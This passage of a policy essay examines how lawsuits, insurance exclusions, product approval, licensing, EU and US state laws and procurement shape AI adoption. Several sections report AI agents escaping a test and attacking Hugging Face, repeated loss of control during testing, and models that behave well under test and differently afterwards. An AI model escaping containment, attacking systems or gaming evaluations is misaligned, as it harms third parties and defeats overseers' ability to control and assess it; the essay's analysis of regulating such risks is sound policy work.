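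The most serious objection Trout considers is that nobody can price the risk. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past crashes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. If the premium is far too low, compulsory insurance subsidises dangerous projects. If no insurer will offer cover at any price, the requirement becomes a ban that applies only to developers who obey the law. Trout also considers the objections that insurers would lobby for their own interests and that compulsory insurance could crowd out direct regulation.

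### Lawsuits against suppliers and producers

Two studies of medical technology by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo show that the effects of liability depend heavily on who gets sued. In the late 1980s, serious problems emerged with jaw implants and silicone breast implants in the United States. Vitek, the leading maker of the jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Its patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek a polymer. The appendix to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* counts 485 separate lawsuits, and in 44% of them DuPont was a defendant and Vitek was not.

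DuPont responded in January 1993 with a letter, reproduced in the appendix, telling customers that "unpredictable and excessive costs" meant it could no longer justify unrestricted sales to implant makers. Within about a year it stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and it continued to supply makers of temporary implants only under contracts with specific risk management requirements. Other suppliers of polymers and silicone also withdrew from the market.

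The draft version of *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the scandal, to measure the effect on other implants. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. Foreign implant makers, who had better access to foreign suppliers, were less affected, which suggests that the loss of materials caused the decline rather than a general fear of implants. The abstract of the published version (Galasso and Luo, 2022) describes the effect as "large and negative" without giving a percentage.

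The suppliers were hardly affected. Galasso and Luo found no fall in polymer patenting, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of the polymer business. They estimated that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from avoided product failures. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

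The second study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), points the other way. It covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them were defendants in 37 large groups of lawsuits, totaling 215,483 individual cases, according to Galasso and Luo's own summary. Each group of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was under way, a defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the product category being litigated to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Other firms in the same category also slowed down, but by less. The decline did not spread to other categories, even technologically similar ones, and it ended soon after the litigation did.

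The devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer, with fewer reports of death and injury, and the firms filed more safety-related patents. This is close to what a selective friction should do, because the delay stayed in the categories where people had been hurt. But the delay may also have held back some safer replacements, since lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during litigation in case the new design becomes evidence that the old one was defective.

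The two cases differ mainly in the defendant's position in the supply chain. A device maker sued over its own product controls the design and earns most of its income from devices, so it has the means and the motive to make the next one safer. DuPont didn't design the implants and made little money from them. Its cheapest way to reduce its risk was to stop selling to implant makers altogether, including those whose implants had nothing wrong with them.

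A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model is in DuPont's position when a start-up builds a medical product on the model, harms patients and goes bankrupt. Galasso and Luo name AI as a natural setting for this problem. They expect suppliers to withdraw where harms are hard to predict and where many customers are small firms likely to go bankrupt. Their withdrawal would be perverse if it removed AI from medicine, where injured people can sue, and left it in fields where the harm is greater but harder to trace. Attackers would lose little, because they could switch to an open-weight model.

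The comparison with DuPont is limited because an AI company has more ways to reduce the risk without leaving a market. It can often monitor how customers use its model, change the model, or cut off a single customer, none of which DuPont could do with a polymer it had already shipped. When an AI company's own product or agents cause the damage, the company is in the position of the device makers, whose experience suggests that lawsuits would slow that product and improve its successors.

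Liability may even speed up the development of protective technology. Galasso and Luo describe an earlier study in which medical device patenting fell significantly in US states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. They attribute the decline to doctors buying less equipment that prevents injuries when they are less afraid of lawsuits.

### Doctors and mock jurors

Doctors who fear lawsuits may not want to use AI because its advice can become evidence in court. In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh model a doctor who chooses between a standard treatment and a non-standard one that is better for some patients. Under the usual legal rule, she is not liable if she chooses the standard treatment, but she may be liable if she chooses the non-standard one and it goes wrong. If she uses AI, its recommendation can help her in court if she followed it and hurt her if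 she did not.

In the model, a physician may be more willing to consult AI when she is almost certain of the right treatment than when she is unsure. If she is almost certain, the AI will probably agree with her, so she can earn the fee for using it at little legal risk. If she is less certain but would still follow her own judgment, the AI is more likely to contradict her and leave a record that the patient's lawyer could use, so she may prefer not to consult it. A more accurate AI can worsen this underuse for some patients, because it increases her expected liability for ignoring the recommendation. Making the AI's recommendation the legal standard reduces underuse for some patients but increases it for others.

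This is a theoretical result, but an experiment with mock jurors supports the idea that a correct AI can create legal risk. Bernstein and colleagues published it in *Nature Health*, and AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the design. The 282 mock jurors read online about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The hospital took a brain scan before giving the patient a drug that can worsen bleeding. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

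Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with its result, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times. When the radiologist had looked once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had looked twice.

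The radiologist's mistake, the AI's warning and the injury were the same in both versions, but the order of work differed, and that changed the verdicts. The figure for the double reading was about the same as in scenarios where the radiologist had no AI. A hospital's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the hospital should either pay for two readings or not use the AI, and both options delay the use of a system that was right about this patient.

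The experiment supports only limited conclusions because participants answered an online survey about one invented case, with no trial and no money at stake. It also doesn't show what would happen if the AI missed the bleed too, although AJMC reports earlier research in which participants blamed radiologists less when the AI had made the same mistake.

### Insurers exclude generative AI

Most businesses have passed part of their AI liability on to insurers without anyone deciding to, because an ordinary liability policy that doesn't mention AI may cover an accident that AI causes. But in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

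Insurance Journal describes three of the ISO exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, whenever they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work. Separately, the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to almost any use or development of AI. In mid-2026 it was still unclear how many insurers would adopt the ISO wording. A lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal expected it to spread quickly, but said some insurers might prefer to charge extra for the risk.

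These exclusions depend on the technology, not on how dangerous its use is. The broadest one applies equally to a shop's chatbot and a hospital's diagnostic assistant if both use generative AI, so it is a roughly uniform friction among firms that buy insurance. It doesn't affect criminals, because they do not buy liability insurance for their crimes.

A firm that loses its insurance remains liable, and the effect on its behaviour depends on its wealth. A firm with large assets now has to pay for AI accidents itself, so it has more reason to be careful. A thinly funded start-up becomes more judgment-proof, because it has less money available to pay victims. If customers and lenders do not insist on cover, the start-up may carry on while the wealthier, more cautious firm waits.

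Nobody has yet measured this in real firms. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of 300 firms in which a language model made the firms' decisions. After 300 simulated days, 84% of firms had adopted AI when they could insure against its failures, compared with 75% when they could not. The simulation held moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insured firms became more careless. It also doesn't show whether the additional adoption was safe or dangerous.

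Insurers still cover some AI risks. According to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's note to policyholders, cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover, and some insurers have confirmed that it pays for fraud and attacks that use AI. A company can therefore insure itself more easily against other people's use of AI than against the consequences of its own. Fenwick also suggests filling the gaps with captive insurers, which Trout would forbid for the largest developers. According to Fenwick, insurers' reasons for retreating from other AI risks include that the systems are opaque and that losses are hard to model and could be very large. These reasons count against the idea that insurers are ready to regulate the most dangerous AI.

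### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over defective software, including AI systems, by treating software as a product. The maker of a defective product is strictly liable, so the injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date.

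Several of the rules make it easier for victims to trace the harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, as long as the claimant shows this is likely. Under the directive, countries can also no longer cap a producer's total liability for identical items. But companies aren't required to carry insurance, so the judgment-proof problem remains.

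The directive addresses some misuse indirectly. A maker can be liable for failing to provide security updates, and it is no less liable for a defect because a hacker exploited it. This gives software companies a reason to adopt AI that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, one of the few cases where liability law encourages the adoption of protective AI.

The directive's coverage does not match how dangerous a product is very well, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to their own property or data. A company could not claim for an escaped AI agent's attack on its servers, and a society could not claim for disinformation that damaged its elections. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially. The exemption protects volunteers but also covers some of the tools that are easiest to misuse. The directive also makes suppliers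 of defective components liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If courts treat a general-purpose AI model as a component, an injured person could sue the model's developer after the start-up that used it had gone bankrupt, much as Vitek's patients sued DuPont.

### Public authorities sue and investigate

Private plaintiffs need a loss worth suing over, but a public authority can act on a near miss. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's experimental agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers or obstructs the community. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had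 not properly secured, and misled the public about its safeguards. The case is weeks old, and no court has tested the allegations.

The state's reasoning is close to the economic case for liability. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release on the suit, the California Attorney General argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. The suit is more selective than an insurance exclusion because it targets the testing of advanced models, which is relevant to capabilities, and because OpenAI cannot easily avoid a court in its home state.

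It is less certain how much the lawsuit would deter reckless testing. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would bring a penalty of at most $200,000, which is very little for a company of its size. If each misled customer counted instead, a million customers could bring a penalty of $2.5 billion. An injunction could matter more than either sum. An order requiring better isolation and monitoring would mainly slow reckless testing, but one that stopped the tests altogether would also delay work that finds dangerous behaviour before release.

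Florida had already sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that it seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation. This is closer to an ordinary product case, and would test whether the older rules apply to a chatbot.

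The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has been investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of television reports. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the headline of CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. So far the investigation has taken up the companies' lawyers' time and created some uncertainty, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

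Deception is a central issue in both the California suit and the FTC's investigation, and this could penalize developers for being open. A developer that publishes its safety commitments and reports its accidents supplies evidence against itself, while one that promises nothing and records little is harder to sue for deception. For two decades the FDA kept accident reports for about 100 categories of device in a database it did not disclose. Galasso and Luo's device study compared these hidden reports with public ones and showed that public information significantly affects the likelihood of litigation. Unless the law requires every developer to report accidents, liability will fall most heavily on those that report them voluntarily.

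## Product approval, professional licences and rules for AI developers

A rule that requires permission can stop a use before it begins, whereas lawsuits come after the harm. Product approval lets a company sell one product for one stated use, such as software that looks for strokes on brain scans. A professional licence lets a qualified person do work that the law forbids to everyone else, such as treating depression. Governments have also begun to place duties on the developers of the most capable models, regardless of how customers use the models.

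Product approval and professional licences apply only in regulated fields. A company needs approval for a stroke detector, but someone can use the same underlying model to write phishing emails without approval because no agency licenses the writing of emails. These rules may separate safe products from unsafe ones within medicine or transport, much as Acemoglu and Lensman's ban on harmful sectors would, but they don't delay dangerous uses elsewhere.

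### Medical devices

A company that wants to sell medical AI in the United States first states what the product is for, which largely determines whether the FDA must review it. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) describes the three routes an application can then take. Under 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

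| Route | Median review, 1995–2024 | Median review, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 134 days | 151 days |
| De Novo | 264 days | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | 349 days | – |

The longer series comes from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* and the 2024 figures from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. High-risk devices waited about seven months longer than 510(k) devices, as they should if the friction is selective, although only four AI devices had gone through premarket approval. But the FDA also takes longer to review novel devices that are not especially risky. In 2024 the median De Novo review took over seven months longer than the median 510(k) review.

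This delay falls mainly on the first company to seek approval for a new type of device. Of the 40 De Novo grants that Alshahrani counted, 22 created product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices by the quicker 510(k) route. About 96% of the 1,614 AI authorisations up to June 2026 used that route. The yearly total of AI authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a much longer delay. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs "three to five additional years" for regulatory approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors before it is widely used (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The source for this figure is *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, a 2022 Brookings Institution essay by the economists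 Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis. The essay discusses regulation as one barrier among several, including poor access to data and misaligned incentives. It didn't measure how long devices took to get from the laboratory to the ward, and it predates most medical uses of language models, so the figure is best read as a rough judgement about all the obstacles together.

The FDA's own review accounts for a small part of the three-to-five-year delay. A 510(k) review of 151 days makes up between 8% and 14% of it, and a De Novo review of 372 days between 20% and 34%. Companies also spend time gathering evidence before they apply, so the full effect of approval is larger. Still, many hospitals do not use AI even for tasks that need no FDA approval. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) found that 27% of US hospitals used AI for operational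 tasks such as scheduling staff, which mostly fall outside medical device law.

It's also unclear how well the review filters out bad products. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the documents for 717 authorised radiology devices. Only 5% had been tested prospectively, meaning on new patients instead of old records, and only 8% had been tested with a human working with the device. A review that accepts old records could miss a failure like that of Epic's sepsis tool. The review may still deter companies with worse products from applying, which a study of authorised devices cannot detect.

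A patient can ask a general-purpose chatbot about a headache immediately. If the chatbot's maker does not market it as a medical device, it may never face the review that a specialised diagnostic product waits months for. When the specialised product is the safer of the two, approval is a perverse friction because it delays the safer option.

### Driverless cars

California requires a driverless taxi company to get permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive without a person at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, got its first permit to test without a driver in October 2018. In December 2022 it applied for the last permit it needed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and the commission granted it in August 2023. Waymo had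 opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, without going through a comparable process. Permits don't explain the whole gap between the two cities, because San Francisco is a harder place to drive.

The safety record since then is very good. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles without a human driver found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have caused, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's later figures, which run to June 2026 and cover about 271 million miles in five areas, show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. The cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), so these results may not apply to country lanes.

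These figures allow a rough estimate of how many serious crashes Waymo's cars would have avoided without the eight-month review. The cars avoid about 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. In May 2023 they gave about 10,000 rides a week across all cities, according to eWeek. If the review prevented another 10,000 rides a week, each ten miles long, it prevented 3.5 million miles of driving over 35 weeks. Over that distance, Waymo's cars would have avoided less than one serious crash.

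The delay would account for more serious crashes if the review pushed back the whole expansion. San Francisco would now be eight months behind, and eight months of driving covers more miles today because the fleet is much larger. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so its cars drove roughly 17 million miles a month between April and June. If the Bay Area's share of recent driving matches its share of the total, about 30%, eight months of driving there comes to 41 million miles, which corresponds to about eight serious crashes. This is probably an upper limit, since Waymo drove fewer miles per month earlier in the year and already offered free driverless rides in the city during the review. Both estimates use the average crash rate across Waymo's cities.

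The harm that the permits prevented is harder to calculate. The commission approved Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, on the same day as Waymo. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* recounts that within two months a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, after which California barred the company's driverless cars. Both companies had passed months of review, and California distinguished between them only when it took away Cruise's permit. In Gans's terms, the harm showed up in use and the adoption was reversible.

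Even with a longer review in 2023, regulators might not have been able to tell the two apart. Waymo's figures imply that an average human driver has one serious crash about every five million miles, so a company could drive that far without one by luck. The evidence that now suggests the delay was harmful comes from driving that regulators allowed.

California also doesn't require an autonomous vehicle permit for cars that need a human to stay ready to take over. It treats these as driver assistance, even if the software steers for most of the trip and the human stops paying attention. Bengio and colleagues cite a forecast that the use of fully driverless cars will still be limited in 2030 because of regulation, infrastructure and cultural resistance. Union campaigns are one form of that resistance.

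### Professional licences

Licensing laws forbid people without a licence from doing certain work for others, such as diagnosing illness or representing clients in court. Applicants must train and pass examinations, and the state can take the licence away for misconduct. An AI system can't hold a licence, so a company that sells AI for such work usually needs a licensed professional to check the output and take responsibility for it. For clinicians, that responsibility includes the legal risk of ignoring the AI's advice.

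Making a licensed professional responsible for the AI's work gives the state someone to punish. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. But the number of professionals also limits how quickly the service can spread, even if the AI is more accurate than they are. People who can't afford a professional lose the most.

Some American states have applied the same idea to AI therapy. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks like scheduling and keeping notes. Nevada bans companies from presenting an AI system as capable of providing mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and to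 protect users' data.

The Illinois law targets a real danger, since a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user can do irreversible harm. Its weakness is that it depends on how a company describes its product, because its definition of therapy excludes self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A company that tests a chatbot in clinical trials and sells it as treatment for depression faces the ban. A general-purpose chatbot or companion app may not, even if thousands of lonely people use it for the same purpose and nobody has tested it on them. The law is selective in that it restricts a careless therapy company more than a licensed therapist with an AI assistant, but it could be perverse if it blocks the tested chatbot and leaves the untested one available.

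### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

A rule that covers only one use of a technology can miss the dangerous use, as happened with nuclear energy. American law has required private companies to obtain a licence for a power reactor since 1954. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators tightened safety requirements and public opposition grew. The United States authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. The weapons programme did not need licences from the civilian regulator, and protests did not stop it. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

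If power stations are the beneficial use of nuclear technology and bombs the dangerous one, the beneficial use was delayed decades longer than the dangerous one. Slowing nuclear power probably did a lot of harm, because utilities burned coal and gas instead. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that the nuclear power stations that did operate had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution.

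Reactor rules existed to prevent reactor accidents, and they may well have slowed careless utilities more than careful ones. They explain only part of the decline, since rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had stopped most new orders before the accident. Some controls did slow the spread of weapons. International inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which every bomb programme needs, so those controls can constrain even a government that has no interest in selling electricity.

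AI law already has a similar division. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European hospital may therefore face more paperwork under the Act for a triage system than an army does for a targeting system, though the army must still follow the laws of war and its own rules.

### A ban on one harm and a delay for many duties

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, three new provisions in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. They ban AI "nudification", the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent, and also cover child sexual abuse material. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell an AI system for nudification, or sell one without reasonable measures to prevent it. The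 ban also covers deployers, the organisations and professionals that use such a system.

This narrow ban blocks little legitimate use, because nudification apps have almost none. The harm is also common. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The requirement for reasonable safety measures extends the ban to general image generators, whose makers might otherwise claim they never intended such use. These generators may now refuse a few harmless requests, such as those for medical illustrations, which slows beneficial uses slightly.

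The ban is hard to enforce because someone can download an open-weight image model, remove its safeguards and run it at home, or use an anonymous website outside Europe. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a pupil who makes such images of a classmate may fall under national criminal law instead. The ban's main effect is probably to remove the easiest tools from app stores and search results, which matters more for people who act on impulse than for determined abusers.

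The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports that the new timetable appeared nine days before the first major duties were due and gave industry up to 16 more months. Systems used in areas such as policing, hiring, education and border control now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products with their own safety laws, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists these dates as the Parliament's proposal from earlier in 2026.

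The postponed duties would have slowed companies down by requiring them to manage risks, document the system, arrange human oversight and assess the system's compliance before selling it. Postponing them also gives companies a reason to release systems sooner, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A careless company can therefore sell a hiring system in 2027 and avoid most of the rules.

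The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) defends the change as making the law easier to follow without losing its benefits. This argument has some merit, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, and an unclear rule tends to delay cautious companies most, since reckless ones are more willing to guess what it requires. That is a reason to finish the standards quickly, but it doesn't justify exempting whatever companies sell in the meantime.

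### Three state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate AI developers rather than particular uses of AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model by its release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers. Unusually, it also covers risks from a company's internal use of its own models (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

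New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 guide from the news service The Paypers, it also requires safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

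None of these laws requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model. New York's legislature first passed a version of its law that would have banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. The remaining requirements can delay a release by the time it takes to write a report, which is short for a company that already tests its models.

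A company's own promises can cause a longer delay. If a developer's framework commits it to withhold a model until certain safeguards work, SB 53 makes it unlawful to break that commitment. A company that made no such specific promise could release a similar model at once, so the law, like the suits for deception, gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Illinois's auditors might reduce this problem by exposing frameworks without meaningful commitments, though an annual audit could come months after a release.

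These laws are probably useful mainly for the information they produce. Legislators and courts could learn from incident reports which models are dangerous, which could make later restrictions more selective. The laws also cover developers whose models could do harm where there is no regulator, as in cyberattacks.

### Does the EU law cover tests inside AI companies?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed a similar incident soon afterwards. The disclosures raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that is not yet on the market. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data, which does not fit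 an agent's accidental escape well.

The strongest textual argument that the Act covers internal use rests on its definition of "putting into service". Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that the definition includes a provider's supply of a system "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a developer that gives its staff in Dublin an unreleased coding agent would be putting it into service.

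An opponent can answer that the phrase applies to AI systems, while the duties for general-purpose models begin only when a model is "placed on the market". The Act's definition of such models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Pistillo replies by citing a recital, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble. Under the recital, a company's model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies usually do this when they use a model internally, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much work.

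A separate exemption covers AI developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Read broadly, it could cover almost everything a laboratory does. Pistillo argues for a narrow reading, because another recital distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. As a possible guide to where the line falls, he cites EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover small experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave and models trained to study how AI works inside, but not an internal system that helps to build a company's next commercial model.

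If courts accepted this reading, the Act would exempt much safety-relevant research but place duties on capability-relevant use, a distinction that few AI rules make. But the Act might not cover the incidents that started the dispute. According to Pistillo, testing before a model enters internal service remains outside the Act. A test that American staff run in California may also lack the necessary connection to the EU, unless someone in Europe uses the results. Extending the Act to all tests would close that gap but slow the evaluations that find dangerous behaviour.

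The European Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not provide enough legal certainty and that the Act would need an update if the exemption did cover such incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while lawyers contested the law's reach. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

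It is also disputed whether the EU could stop a deployment. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, argues that the AI Office can't keep models off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. The text of the Act gives the Commission somewhat more power than that. The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. But regulators have to learn of a problem before they can act on it. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, complained that regulators had learned of the escape "from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. It also reports that the AI Office has struggled to get access to some frontier models.

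### Regulating uses or regulating models

Supporters of use-specific rules can point out that harm is easier to judge in context. California can count crashes by driverless taxis and the FDA can ask how often a system misses a stroke, but a general-purpose model has no single use. A rule for hospitals can also be strict without delaying programmers or translators. But an attacker does not need to enter a regulated field. Stricter rules for medical devices or taxis would not have slowed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

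A rule on models would cover companies that are easy to find, and would apply before anyone chose a use. Lagodinsky argues that the risk "materializes with technological availability" rather than with a public release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on regulating frontier AI, proposes that governments seriously consider an approval system for the most capable models, and gives the FDA as one example. Such a system could delay a dangerous model even if nobody had yet thought of the attack the model made possible.

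But the rule would delay patching tools along with hacking tools, and it would become counterproductive once attackers could download an open-weight model of similar ability. Supporters can reply that the rule gains time while open-weight models remain well behind. Even then, the time helps only if defenders get access during the review or strengthen their systems in other ways.

Approval also requires a test that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. If regulators copied the FDA's quickest route, a company could show that each new model was substantially equivalent to the last, even as the models became far more capable over several generations. *Certified Safe* itself recommends that governments make several preparations before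 applying approval rules to frontier models. A government that skipped them could delay every use of a new model by months and still approve dangerous models.

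## Government and military procurement

Procurement rules slow governments' own use of AI. In the United States, an agency that wants to test new models for dangerous abilities must follow much the same rules as one that wants to use facial recognition on protesters. Most of the rules exist to prevent waste, favouritism and security breaches, so there is little reason to expect them to slow surveillance more than testing.

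### How an American agency buys AI

A benefits agency that wants software to flag suspicious claims first needs money to buy it. According to the Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it funds, so the agency has to guess which AI it will want by then. A central Technology Modernization Fund can provide money sooner, but the agency must complete extensive paperwork and usually repay the money.

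The agency then chooses a supplier under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, usually by inviting competing bids. A losing bidder can protest, and the office that hears most protests has up to 100 days to decide. If the software runs in the cloud, the supplier also needs clearance from FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. An agency official must separately assess the system's security and grant an "authorization to operate", and a major change typically requires another assessment.

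Separate guidance from the White House budget office addresses harm. A use counts as "high-impact" if the software's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. The agency must then test the software before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and offer a way to appeal. Agencies often run a pilot before full deployment. Surveying claimants about the pilot can take another six to nine months, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires advance approval for some government surveys.

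| Step | What officials examine | What happens to a risky system |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Cost and priority | It waits like any other |
| Competition | Price, quality, fairness to bidders | It waits like any other |
| Security authorisation | Protection of data and networks | It stops if it is insecure |
| Testing and impact assessment | Errors, effects on rights and safety | It stops if the agency finds serious harm |
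| Pilot | Performance with real users | It stops if somebody looks for the harm |
| Full use | Monitoring results, appeals | The agency can withdraw it |

A security authorisation covers only some dangers. Software can pass if it keeps claimants' data safe, even if it wrongly accuses thousands of them of fraud.

Anthropic's experience shows how long the security steps can take. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its Claude models obtained FedRAMP authorisation at the highest level in June 2025, and a month later the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024, however, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special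 government version through partner companies' platforms. An agency can avoid part of the wait by buying through a contractor that already has approval, whatever it plans to do with the system.

### Unfinished safety checks

Most civilian agencies must publish an annual list of their AI uses. Brookings compared the lists from 2023 to 2025 and also drew on federal job advertisements, official memoranda, public submissions and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than the year before and about five times as many as in 2023. Five large agencies listed over half of the 2025 uses.

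Of the uses whose stage was known, nearly 60% were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, and more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

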